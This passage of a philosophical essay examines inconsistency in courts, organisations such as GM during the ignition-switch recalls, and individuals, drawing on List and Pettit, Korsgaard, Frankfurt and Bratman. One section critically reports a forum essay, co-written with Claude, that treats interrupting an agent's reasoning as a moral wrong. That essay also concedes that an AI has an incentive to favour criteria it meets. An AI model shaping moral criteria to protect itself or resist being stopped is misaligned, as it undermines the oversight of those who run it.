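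The case of the three judges shows why. Exactly two judges accept that the contract was valid, exactly two accept that the defendant broke it, and exactly two accept that these are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, it doesn't matter which two judges support a proposition or which proposition they support, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the contract was both valid and broken, which implies that the contract was valid, a proposition the court has rejected.

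The argument extends to larger courts. If judges are added in pairs, with one accepting both premises and the other rejecting both, the three propositions will still have equal support. An even number of judges may split equally over liability, and then the court must either accept both liability and its denial or accept neither.

### The price of a consistent court

A court that votes only on the premises avoids the contradiction by giving up systematicity. The judges vote on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, but the court infers liability from those results instead of putting it to a vote. The defendant then loses, although two of the three judges think he should win.

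The result can be even further from what the members think. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one. Voting on the premises therefore commits the workers to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

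Voting on premises can favour either side. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes a court that must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two judges therefore support a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground, so the court refuses the retrial if it votes on the grounds separately.

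The procedure also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge B thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. If she expects to lose on the second point, she can still prevent a ruling against the defendant by voting that the contract was invalid. The court's rulings would then be consistent, but one would rest on a vote she did not believe in.

Premise voting also requires agreement about which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit observe that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. In a contract court, legal doctrine determines which propositions are the premises. Members of a political party may have no such doctrine, and some may be so sure that the party should not cut hospital spending that they treat this as a reason to abandon the tax cut.

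A group can instead relax one of the other conditions. It can give up anonymity by letting one member, or a board of directors, resolve contradictions. It can hope that discussion will align its members' views. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can be arranged from left to right so that, for any given proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The three judges cannot be arranged this way. The group can also demand larger majorities and leave some questions open. With three questions, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, but in a court of three that means unanimity, so these judges would leave all three questions open.

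The theorem makes it harder to blame anyone for a group's inconsistency. A contradiction in a court's rulings does not show that any judge was confused, and more careful judges would not prevent further contradictions.

### Policy, practice and purpose

The court's inconsistency arises from its members' honest votes, but companies and public bodies can also be inconsistent because they say one thing and do another. Sociologists call this decoupling when it lasts. In the classic account, published in 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules and departments because the outside world regards them as proper, rather than because they help with the work. Following all of them might make an organisation work badly, but rejecting them would lose it public support, so it adopts them, avoids close inspection, and lets its staff carry on much as before.

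The doctor's practice might adopt a rule that someone must review each patient's need for sleeping pills every three months. If the reviews rarely happen, the staff's actions are inconsistent with the policy. Suppose instead that the reviews always happen, but each one consists of a nurse asking whether the patient would like to carry on. The staff then follow the policy, but it is a means that does not serve the practice's end, because just as many patients remain dependent on the pills.

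Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish these two forms. They argue that demands for accountability and transparency put organisations under growing pressure to do what their policies require. This may reduce the gap between policy and practice, but it does little to make the policies work. Wijen (2014) applied the distinction to sustainability standards, arguing that compliance with a standard can come at the expense of its purpose. The risk is greatest where outsiders struggle to see what firms do or to trace its effects. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, a commentary on Wijen's article, treat the gap between policy and practice as the classic form.

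An institution can use means that don't serve its ends without being inconsistent. If the practice sincerely believes that its reviews reduce dependence, it is mistaken, but its beliefs, goals and actions may still be consistent. It becomes inconsistent once it has figures showing that the reviews achieve nothing and still cites the reviews as proof that it takes dependence seriously.

Nils Brunsson, in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), argues that decoupling talk from action can help an organisation survive. Many organisations depend on groups with incompatible demands. Suppose a city council needs the support of residents who want less traffic and of businesses that want a wider road. It can publish a plan to cut traffic and then widen the road. According to Brunsson, the council's talk compensates for the action and makes it easier, because the residents have already received something.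 A council that insisted on consistency might lose one group's support altogether.

This may explain why such inconsistency lasts, but any benefit goes to the council, while the residents who bought houses beside the road because they believed the plan have lost by it. The explanation also doesn't show that anybody intended the result. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When managers knew much more than outsiders about the firm's conduct, they tended to decouple deliberately, according to how they saw their interests. When outside groups made competing demands, gaps tended to emerge without a plan, depending on how far managers agreed about what the outside world wanted.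 The inconsistency in Brunsson's council could have arisen in either way, and its published plan and its road would look the same in both cases.

### Auditing an organisation

The usual way to measure decoupling is to compare stated policy with conduct. An auditor at a medical practice might find that 120 of the 200 patients due for a review of their sleeping pills had received one, so the practice followed its policy 60 per cent of the time. The practice could raise that figure to 100 per cent by abolishing the rule or making it so vague that anything counts as a review. The figure also doesn't measure whether the reviews help. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes this point about corporate social responsibility, and calls on researchers to shift from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what the programmes do for society and the environment.

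An audit that relies on documents is even weaker, because the documents may reflect what the institution officially claims to do rather than what it does. For example, the minutes of a meeting can record an agreement to act when everyone present knew that nothing would happen.

A noise audit instead measures how consistently an organisation treats identical cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). Executives wrote descriptions of realistic cases, and underwriters priced them independently. For each pair of underwriters who had priced the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two prices by their average. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, which gives 55 per cent. The median for all the pairs was also 55 per cent, while the executives had expected about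 10 per cent.

An underwriter's quotation commits the company, so this is more than disagreement among members. A customer's premium depends on which underwriter happens to pick up the file, and the company acts as though the same risk were worth both $9,500 and $16,700.

The audit cannot show which price is right. If all the underwriters charged every customer twice what the risk justified, they would agree perfectly and the company would score zero. The audit also doesn't detect conflicts between departments with different jobs. Sales staff might promise customers quick payment while claims staff had orders to delay, even though each department could be free of noise. And because the audit compares different people on a single occasion, it doesn't show how much one underwriter's prices vary from week to week.

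Neither method would easily detect an organisation that fails to combine what its employees know. To find such a failure, someone has to trace particular facts through the organisation and ask who knew them when a decision was made.

### The ignition switch

In March 2014, the board of General Motors (GM) hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. The company had just begun recalling small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because their ignition switches turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM employees had known about the stalling for about ten years. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents, as he told the Senate in *Examining Accountability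 and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014).

His findings and the account of them in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) show how the relevant facts were spread out.

| Who | What they knew | What they lacked or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer in charge of the switch | He approved it in 2002 although it fell below specification, and approved a stronger one in 2006 | He kept the old part number and later denied making the change |
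| Engineers and committees studying the stalls, 2004–2006 | The key could slip and stop the engine | They did not realise that this disabled the airbags |
| Staff studying airbag failures, from 2007 | Airbags were failing in Cobalts, but not in those made after model year 2007 | They did not know that the switch had changed |
| A Wisconsin state trooper and a team from Indiana University, 2006–2007 | The slipped key explained why the airbags had failed in a fatal crash | They had no control over recalls |
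| Senior executives | According to Valukas, nothing about the switch until December 2013 | They lacked all of the above |

GM had a committee whose design should have prevented this. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch*, explains that its members represented different vehicle systems so that they could recognise when a fault in one part affected another. A presentation to this committee in March 2005 listed two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. The company had already told dealers about the stalling and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings.

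Valukas attributes much of the delay to engineers classifying stalling as an annoyance to customers rather than a safety problem, because they did not understand the effect on the airbags. This let them consider whether each remedy was worth its cost, which GM's own rules prohibited for safety problems. The trooper's report was in GM's files from 2007, but none of the engineers studying the switches reported seeing it until 2014. The unchanged part number also misled them, because older and newer cars seemed to contain the same switch but had very different accident records. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took apart switches from different years and found the difference, but GM did not order the recall until ten months later.

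GM had divided beliefs, in the sense used for individuals. Lewis kept his beliefs about a street and a railway apart until he compared them, and GM's staff kept what they knew about the stalls apart from what they knew about the airbags. Lewis could correct himself with a moment's thought, but at GM one employee had to find out what another knew, and many had little reason to try. Employees described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes a newspaper report in which an anonymous executive described a culture of staying in one's box and letting nobody else into it.

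GM was also inconsistent about its goals. Its employees told Valukas's team that "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant", and also that "cost is everything". GM's training material on safety reviews did not mention weighing costs against benefits, so an auditor who read only the documents would have found no fault with GM. Meanwhile, GM was cutting its engineering staff and routinely buying parts from the lowest bidder. Employees who wanted a change that affected other vehicles also became responsible for its cost in those vehicles.

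Valukas thinks cost mattered because the engineers had failed to recognise a safety defect. Jennings and Trautman disagree. They think pressure to save money and keep quiet makes people more likely to underestimate a danger in the first place, even if nobody deliberately chooses money over safety. If they are right, better communication between departments would have helped less than Valukas's account implies, because each department would still have had a motive not to see the danger.

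Other critics doubt that the engineers were so ignorant. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report omitted evidence that GM's senior management regarded stalling itself as a safety defect, and that the report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. Valukas was not disinterested, since GM had commissioned his report and he was among the lawyers who represented the company in its settlement with prosecutors the following year.

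On the prosecutors' account, scattered knowledge is also a poor explanation for the last two years of delay, because the people handling the problem had by then put the facts together and acted on them fairly coherently. The Department of Justice (2015) charged that GM personnel knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. The law required the company to report a safety defect within five business days, but employees took the matter outside the normal recall process to gain time to prepare their explanations. Meanwhile, GM dealers kept selling used cars with the switch and certifying them as safe. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers.

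GM's correction was abrupt. Jennings and Trautman report that between January and late May 2014 the company announced 29 recalls covering almost 15.4 million vehicles. This fits the pattern of stability harm, in which an inconsistency causes little visible trouble until some strain exposes it.

The number of people harmed is harder to state exactly. The Department of Justice noted that GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015. GM's compensation fund approved 124 of the 473 death claims it received, according to Just Auto. It also approved claims for 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million in all, according to *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2015). The fund's lawyers rejected claims that showed no connection with the switch, but an approved claim was not a court finding that the switch had caused the death.

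### Who is answerable

Valukas concluded that everyone at GM had a responsibility to fix the problem, but nobody took responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in government in 1980 and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

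Thompson preferred to ask of each person whether she contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her. An official who should have foreseen that others would misuse her work, or who should have found out more, cannot plead ignorance. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, or only the organisation, because this treats a junior official who objected like the one who overruled her.

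By this test, the GM engineer who kept the old part number is more to blame than a committee member who never heard of the change. But the blame individuals deserve may add up to less than the harm seems to warrant, because many of the people involved each made a small and partly excusable mistake. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that this is a reason to hold the group itself responsible as well. On their view, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does. GM plainly met the first and third conditions. Whether it could understand what was at stake depends on whether knowledge that employees hold separately counts as the company's.

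In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court held that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments. If the compartments were not added together, a company could protect itself by making sure that no employee ever learned enough to be guilty.

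Critics object that adding up innocent beliefs cannot produce a guilty mind. If one clerk knows the law and another knows what a customer withdrew, perhaps nobody knows the bank is breaking the law. Calling this knowledge turns carelessness about communication into deliberate wrongdoing, which carries heavier penalties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, a 2010 civil case about false claims for public money, another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's knowledge this way. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that even the Bank of New England decision gives the doctrine little support, because there was evidence that individual employees at the bank knew enough to be at fault.

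The choice of rule greatly affects when GM counts as having known of the danger. Some of its engineers knew by 2005 that the key could slip, and whoever designed the airbag system presumably knew that it needed the key to be in the "run" position. If we combine what they knew, GM knew of the danger about seven years before the date that prosecutors chose. The prosecutors did not need to combine employees' knowledge, since they alleged that particular employees had understood the whole problem by 2012.

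The objection to adding up beliefs is persuasive against the word "knew". It would be odd to say that Lewis knew his map of Princeton was wrong merely because he had all the information needed to work it out. But an organisation can be at fault for remaining ignorant. The judge in the bank's case also told the jury that it could infer wilfulness from flagrant indifference to the reporting rules. Flagrant indifference better describes what a company does wrong when it ignores repeated warnings that its departments are not sharing information. The charge then depends on what the company did about the divisions among its employees, and does not require a mind that had already put the facts together.

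GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges, and JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reported that prosecutors would charge no individual employees. GM had dismissed 15 people. In later work, Thompson proposed giving named people responsibility in advance for how an organisation is designed, including whether warnings reach someone who can act on them. An official with that responsibility at GM could not have excused herself in 2014 by saying she had never heard of the switch.

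## The view that inner unity matters in itself

Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Plato think fragmentation is bad apart from its results. Suppose the family doctor goes on praising caution and printing prescriptions until she retires. No inspector ever asks for her figures, none of her patients comes to harm, and she is usually home for supper. If fragmentation is bad only because of its results, there is little wrong with her life. Some of these philosophers argue that her divisions still make her less of an agent, and others that being divided is bad in itself.

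### Plato's thieves

In the first book of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that injustice benefits the unjust person, most of all when it is done on a large scale. Cities punish pickpockets, he says, but everyone envies a tyrant who enslaves a whole city and takes its treasure. Socrates gets him to agree that a band of thieves could not carry out a robbery if they were unjust to one another, because they would be too busy fighting among themselves. Socrates then persuades him that injustice causes this kind of conflict wherever it occurs, even within a single soul, so a completely unjust person could achieve nothing.

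Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, points out the obvious difficulty that unjust people seem to achieve a great deal. Socrates partly answers this by saying that thieves who succeed must have kept some justice among themselves. But this makes unity sound like a tool that the thieves need only in order to rob people.

Plato's fuller answer compares the soul to a city. A city has rulers who decide what to do, soldiers who carry out their decisions, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants who supply what everyone needs. The corresponding parts of the soul are reason, spirit and appetite. Plato argues that these are distinct because they can oppose one another. A thirsty man may refuse a drink that he judges to be bad for him, and the part of him that refuses cannot be the part that wants it. Spirit, the source of anger and indignation, can also turn on appetite,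 as when Leontius craved the sight of some corpses and cursed his own eyes for it. A city or a soul is just when each part does its own work and does not take over another's. A just person brings the three parts into harmony, becomes one person instead of many, and only then acts.

### Acting as a whole person

Korsgaard takes that last step almost literally. She begins by distinguishing an action from a mere event in someone's body, such as a blush or a twitch. Suppose hurry makes the doctor's finger hit "print" before she has thought, as dust might make her sneeze. Something in her has produced a prescription, but she has not really prescribed. An action is hers only if it comes from her as a whole. Similarly, a Spartan's attack on an Athenian is an act of war by Sparta only if he is a soldier acting under the direction of its rulers.

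What Korsgaard calls the combat model doesn't explain what could make a movement come from the whole person. It treats reason and passion as two forces fighting for control, and if the stronger one simply wins, the person only watches. Delaere, in *Practical Identity*, considers adding a sort of captain who stands above both forces and chooses between them, but then it is a mystery who this captain is. Korsgaard prefers a constitutional model, which she finds in Plato. In this model, appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision. The person is distinct from her reason, just as a country is distinct from its parliament. When reason overrules a passion, she acts well because her constitution gives reason that job.

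Reason then needs some principle for accepting or rejecting proposals. Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, defends this step with a conflict of desires. Suppose the doctor wants both to be careful and to be quick, and a principle leads her to choose care. If she regarded that principle as a third force that happened to push toward care, she would be watching a fight again. She therefore has to regard the principle as her own, and it has to be general. If a full waiting room is a good enough reason to print the prescription tonight, it is a good enough reason on any evening that is similar in the relevant ways. If a person's choices never committed her to anything beyond the present moment, nothing would distinguish her from each impulse as it came. She would be unable to act, because she would be what Korsgaard calls "a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".

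On this view, to act is to constitute oneself, because a person makes herself into one agent by choosing on a principle. The agent does not exist before that choice.

If only a unified person can act, it seems that a badly divided person never does anything and can't be blamed. Korsgaard answers by comparing actions to houses. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so a leaking roof makes it a bad house by a standard that comes from what a house is. A mansion that blocks the neighbours' view of a lake may be bad for the neighbourhood, but that doesn't make it a bad house. A builder whose roofs leak is still building houses, but he is building them badly. In the same way, a person whose principles leave her divided still acts, but her actions are defective as actions. And it makes as little sense to ask why an agent should be unified as to ask why a house should provide shelter.

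Korsgaard's example of a defective agent is Jeremy, a student who sits down one evening to prepare for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a bookshop to look at a book with an enticing title, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. Each impulse stops him from carrying out the one before, and Korsgaard concludes that he is "almost completely incapable of effective action".

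Korsgaard thinks Jeremy's trouble goes beyond getting nothing done, because a constitution's authority does not come from its results. A jury's acquittal stands even if new evidence later shows that the defendant was guilty, and the winner of an election takes office even if a rival would have done the job better. If procedures got their authority from good results, people would set them aside whenever they knew the result would be bad. She argues that citizens accept such procedures because they could not act together without them, and that a person likewise needs a constitution to act at all, whether or not it gets her what she wants.

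Korsgaard also argues that full unity requires morality. Rose-Barry (2017) objects in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* that this claim cannot account for evil. The claim about agency can be considered separately.

### How much unity agency requires

Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, doubts that an agent has to identify with a principle. He borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. When it is time to sign the papers, she cannot do it, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. She need not want other mothers to do the same, or want to do it again herself with a later child. Yet her choice expresses who she is as deeply as any choice could, and it would be strange to call her just a collection of impulses.

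Korsgaard could reply that the mother has not reflected enough, and that if she stepped back from her desire, it would look like just another force acting on her. But Garnett points out that a person can step back from a principle too. The doctor might come to see her devotion to caution as something her medical school drummed into her. If being able to step back from a desire shows that it is not really part of the person, then the same is true of principles.

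His other main objection is that "unity" changes meaning during the argument. In a thin sense, anyone who has a principle of choice is unified, because the principle settles which of her desires she acts on. Jeremy is unified in this sense, because his principle is to do whatever he most wants at the moment, and he follows it all evening. To call him disunified, Korsgaard needs a thicker sense, in which a unified person's principle also keeps her projects from wrecking one another.

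Even then, his evening may not be a symptom of anything, since a perfectly just person could have the same one. Garnett changes the story so that the book is a rare edition Jeremy wants to give his father, and Neil is someone whose love he hopes to win. Jeremy now has three serious projects and weighs them carefully at each turn, but he still ends up at home with a headache.

Korsgaard's argument shows at most that agents need unity in the thin sense. Unity in the thicker sense might be like cleverness or agility, which are good for an agent to have but not part of being an agent. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, and republics deliberately separate their powers, but this does not make the house or the republics' constitutions defective.

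Similar problems arise over time. Derek Parfit imagined a Russian nobleman who is a socialist in his youth and plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles and not as reasons. Garnett replies that even an admirable person might learn that she would decline morally, and might then have a duty to limit the damage her later self could do. She would be in conflict with her future self, but no principle she could adopt now would remove the conflict.

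Garnett's distinction between the two senses of unity matters for ordinary cases of fragmentation, such as the family doctor's. She considers her options, decides and acts, and she can say why she did so. She already has much more unity than the argument about heaps could show to be necessary. If she would be better off with even more, it must be for some other reason.

### A divided will

Frankfurt looks for unity in what a person cares about. People have desires, including desires about which of their desires should move them. Delaere summarises the account as saying that full-blooded action occurs when the agent identifies with the motives that move her.

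Frankfurt says that an addict who takes a drug but hates his craving for it does not have a divided will. The addict does not identify with the craving, so he is entirely on one side of the struggle, even though the craving overpowers his will. A person's will is divided when he is on both sides, so that there is no settled answer to what he really wants. A wholehearted person is settled about what she wants, though she may still feel temptation and need not be especially enthusiastic. She is satisfied with where she stands, in the sense that she has no interest in changing it.

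This separates two versions of the doctor. In one, she sides completely with caution and is annoyed with herself each time she gives in to pressure from the queue, so she is akratic but her will is undivided. In the other, she also half admires the brisk doctor who never keeps anyone waiting, and wants to be like that. She would remain divided even if she never printed another needless prescription.

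Frankfurt thinks a divided will is bad for a person no matter what she wants. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004) he compares it to a self-contradictory belief. A belief in both p and not-p must fail to be true, whatever p stands for. Likewise, if part of a person's will favours something and part opposes it, one part can succeed only if the other fails, whether she is choosing a career or planning a murder. She is then working against herself, and Frankfurt even identifies wholeheartedness with self-love. He also holds that a person's ranking of the things she cares about, by their importance to her, is her answer to the question of how to live, so someone who cannot rank them has not answered it. Van Gils finds the same "Unification Ideal" in Frankfurt and Korsgaard, who both think that people have the task of putting what they care about in order.

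The comparison with belief is most convincing for what Gunnarsson calls inherent conflicts, in which pursuing one value undermines the other. It is less convincing when only circumstances prevent someone from satisfying both values. Hiring a sleep nurse could satisfy both the brisk doctor and the careful doctor, but no change in the world could make p and not-p both true. A person who gets only one of two things she wants may also have a better life than someone who wholeheartedly wanted very little and got it.

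Frankfurt accepts that a wholehearted person may be "dreadfully and irredeemably wicked". Caring about things makes her life meaningful, and in that respect good for her, though it may be terrible for everyone else.

### Integrity as an integrated self

In *Integrity and Fragmentation*, Cottingham favours an older idea of integrity, which survives in the word's link to "integration". On this view, a person of integrity understands the significance of her various goals and desires, and knows the place of each in her plan for her life. The philosopher Gabriele Taylor similarly held that a person of integrity has a unified life and a whole self. Cottingham complains that when newspapers praise the integrity of a minister who resigns over a scandal, as they often do, the word means little more than minimal decency, since she was usually quite happy with her conduct until someone exposed it.

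Cottingham asks for more than Frankfurt does. Frankfurt's addict has an undivided will because he sides against his craving. Cottingham thinks that someone who controls his desires by force is still divided, though he may deserve credit for behaving well. Following Freud and Jung, Cottingham argues that people often do not know why a desire has such power over them, and that the source may lie in early childhood. Integration therefore requires them to bring such desires to the surface and acknowledge them. He cites the end of *The Tempest*, where Prospero, after bullying Caliban for most of the play, finally acknowledges the "thing of darkness" as his own. On this account, the doctor would need to find out why a full waiting room bothers her so much, which she cannot do just by resolving every January to be stricter. Perhaps she cannot bear anyone to be cross with her.

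Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue*, blames modern society for much of this fragmentation. It separates work from leisure, public from private and corporate from personal, and gives each its own norms. It also separates childhood and old age from the rest of life. People learn to think about what is distinctive in each part rather than about their life as a whole. MacIntyre objects partly because this leaves no room for virtue. Someone who is honest only in committee meetings has a professional skill rather than a virtue, because a virtue has to show itself in very different situations. If he is right, a life divided in this way lacks something even when its parts never conflict.

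A compartmentalised life can still seem innocent. Cottingham imagines a man who works hard at the office and is idle at weekends, or who eats carefully but likes an occasional binge. Liberal societies welcome a variety of values, and Cottingham asks why one person's life shouldn't contain them too. He admits that he has no decisive argument against this. He prefers integration chiefly because it makes a life more stable, and another defence of the integrated self is that it helps decent people act on their moral judgements. Both reasons concern the effects of integration on people. Only MacIntyre's point suggests that a compartmentalised life would be worse even if it ran smoothly, and it depends on his view that a person's virtues belong to her life as a whole.

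Cottingham also denies that integration is enough for a good life. He describes a politician who loves only money and power, and who lies, destroys evidence, sues his critics and wins. The politician is fully integrated, because he has worked out honestly what he wants and brought all his desires into line with it. Cottingham thinks his life still lacks meaning and value, because people cannot create value by committing themselves to something and can only respond to values that exist independently of their choices. Frankfurt, by contrast, would allow that the politician's life might be meaningful and in one way good for him. Someone who rejects objective values will find Cottingham's claim harder to accept, but on either view an integrated life can be wicked.

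### Coherence as a basis for morality

If coherence matters in itself, it may matter in other agents as well as in oneself. Brian Lindsay's *Structural Morality* (2026), a non-academic forum essay written with the AI system Claude, develops this idea into a general account of right and wrong. Lindsay wants the account to cover any sufficiently organised entity, whether human, artificial or alien, without first settling whether the entity is conscious. He counts something as an agent to the extent that its internal states stand in stable relations, change in response to feedback, are too complex for a single label, and are accessible to others through communication or inference. People and AI systems can meet these conditions, unlike thermostats.

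One of the essay's six principles makes it wrong to fracture another agent's coherence. Lindsay distinguishes three ways of doing this, which the doctor's practice manager could illustrate:

- **Obstruction** prevents an agent from acting on its own structure. The manager might lock the doctor out of the records she needs for her reviews.
- **Contradiction** puts an agent where no action preserves all its commitments. The manager might insist on five-minute appointments and also on a full review of every patient.
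- **Corruption** alters an agent's internal states so that they no longer fit together as they did. The manager might slip her a drug that stopped her caring about patients she still believed she should protect.

Cutting off a chain of reasoning one step before its conclusion fractures an agent's coherence, while ending it at its natural close does not, because the interrupted agent was still on what the essay calls a productive trajectory. An agent caught in an endless loop is not on such a trajectory, so stopping it from outside may preserve its coherence.

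Lindsay and Claude acknowledge that they stipulate the six principles and do not derive them from anything more basic. They warn that an AI system has an incentive to favour criteria that it meets. They also concede that the distinction between productive and unproductive trajectories depends on a norm that their framework does not supply, and they leave its application to local judgement.

The last concession is serious. When the police arrest a swindler halfway through a fraud, they interrupt a coherent plan that is plainly aimed at a goal. Other principles in the essay may condemn his lies, but his coherence seems to deserve the same protection as his victims'. Denying this requires a view about which plans ought to succeed, and facts about coherence cannot provide one. The essay usefully shows what a morality of coherence would forbid, but it gives a sceptic no reason to think that coherence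 has value.

### Whether the value is only that of agency

A critic can accept much of what Plato, Korsgaard and Frankfurt say and still deny that unity matters in itself. Plato's thieves need unity to rob, Korsgaard's agent needs it to act, and Frankfurt's divided person keeps defeating herself. If unity matters because people cannot be effective agents without it, it seems to matter only for the sake of agency. Fragmentation would then be bad only when, and because, it harms agency.

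Korsgaard replies by distinguishing what we use to get a result from what makes something the thing it is. A driver uses petrol to get to work and would lose nothing if she could get there without it, but having walls and a roof is part of what it is to be a house. Unity cannot be a tool that an agent uses, because without some unity there is no agent to use it. On this constitutive view, a loss of unity is itself agency harm rather than a cause of later agency harm, even if nothing else ever goes wrong.

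Korsgaard adds that nobody can decline to be an agent in the way they can decline to build houses. She writes, in a sentence Garnett quotes, that "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action". Someone who asks why they should bother with unity, and waits for a good answer before deciding, is already acting as an agent.

The reply defeats the suggestion that unity is merely a tool, but it does not give unity a value separate from the value of agency, which needs its own defence. David Enoch has asked why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", who behaves much like an agent but has no interest in constituting himself. It may not help to say that agency is inescapable, since someone forced to play chess may have no reason to play it well. Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton have criticised Korsgaard's case for the value of autonomous choice, and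 *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) modifies her argument to meet their objections. Millgram (2013) argues that most of these philosophers share a mistaken conception of agency, which he describes as the mainstream view, on which agents are unified.

Even if the constitutive reply succeeds, it applies only to the unity that agency consists in. Suppose two doctors treat their patients equally well, achieve equally much of what they set out to do, and are equally content. One is single-minded, while the other is divided in ways that never harm her. Both are agents, so Korsgaard's argument about heaps gives no reason to favour either. Frankfurt would say that the divided doctor is at odds with herself, and MacIntyre would say that her virtues do not extend across her life. Anyone who thinks the single-minded doctor has the better life for such reasons, with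 everything else equal, believes that unity matters in itself. Many people find this plausible, but the arguments from agency give little reason for others to accept it.

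## The view that inconsistency matters only through lost agency and instability

The single-minded doctor and her divided colleague serve their patients and themselves equally well, and many philosophers would say that neither is better than the other. On this reductive view, inconsistency is bad only when it causes or constitutes agency harm or stability harm, and nobody has a reason to mind it otherwise.

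Reductionists can object to more inconsistencies than it may seem. Stability harm is an increased risk, so it can occur even if no disaster follows. The doctor who retired before anyone asked for her figures was lucky, because for years an inspection could have forced her patients off their pills within a week. Reductionists can object to that risk, just as they would object to someone driving for years with bad brakes without an accident. A counterexample to their view therefore has to involve an inconsistency that carries no such risk.

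### Plans that defeat each other

Michael Bratman explains why clashing plans damage agency by looking at the purpose of plans. Nobody has time to work out every action from scratch, so people settle some matters in advance and treat them as fixed. Suppose the doctor decides in March to take her daughter to the coast in the first week of August. She can now book a replacement for that week, and her daughter can turn down a summer job. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that plans can be useful in this way only if they are consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs, and if she settles on the means in time. If the doctor also promises to cover the practice that week, her daughter and her colleagues will be relying on things that cannot both happen.

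Bratman does not make the same demand of everything people aim at. He imagines a man playing two video games, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Since each is hard to hit, he improves his chances of hitting one by aiming at both. His aims conflict, but he doesn't defeat himself as long as he makes no plans that depend on hitting both.

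If consistent plans are only a useful habit, it is unclear why anyone should keep to the habit when it is useless. Suppose the doctor has promised to be in two places on the same day, but knows that one of the events will not take place. She would gain nothing by correcting her diary. In later work, Bratman answers that a person with incoherent plans has no settled position on the matter for her actions to express, so in that respect she does not govern herself. He adds that people have reason to govern themselves when they can. On this view, as on Korsgaard's, the clash is itself a loss of agency. But a clash between two plans for lunch would then be only a tiny loss, since it hardly matters whether someone governs herself about lunch.

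Dutch books and money pumps offer firmer proof of harm only under several assumptions. A trader could use them to take money from an incoherent agent whatever happens, but the trader must know the agent's attitudes and want to exploit them. The agent must care about money, keep the same preferences throughout, and judge each offer separately. The rain agent would pay 0.6 for either ticket alone, but once she holds one, she may see that buying the other would guarantee her a loss, and refuse it.

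Someone with circular preferences can also protect herself by refusing a trade. If she has swapped B for A and A for C, she can decline to pay to get B back. She then keeps her money but is left with C, although she would rather have B. Her preferences still hinder her, but this harm is milder than endless losses, and it arises only if someone offers her the trades.

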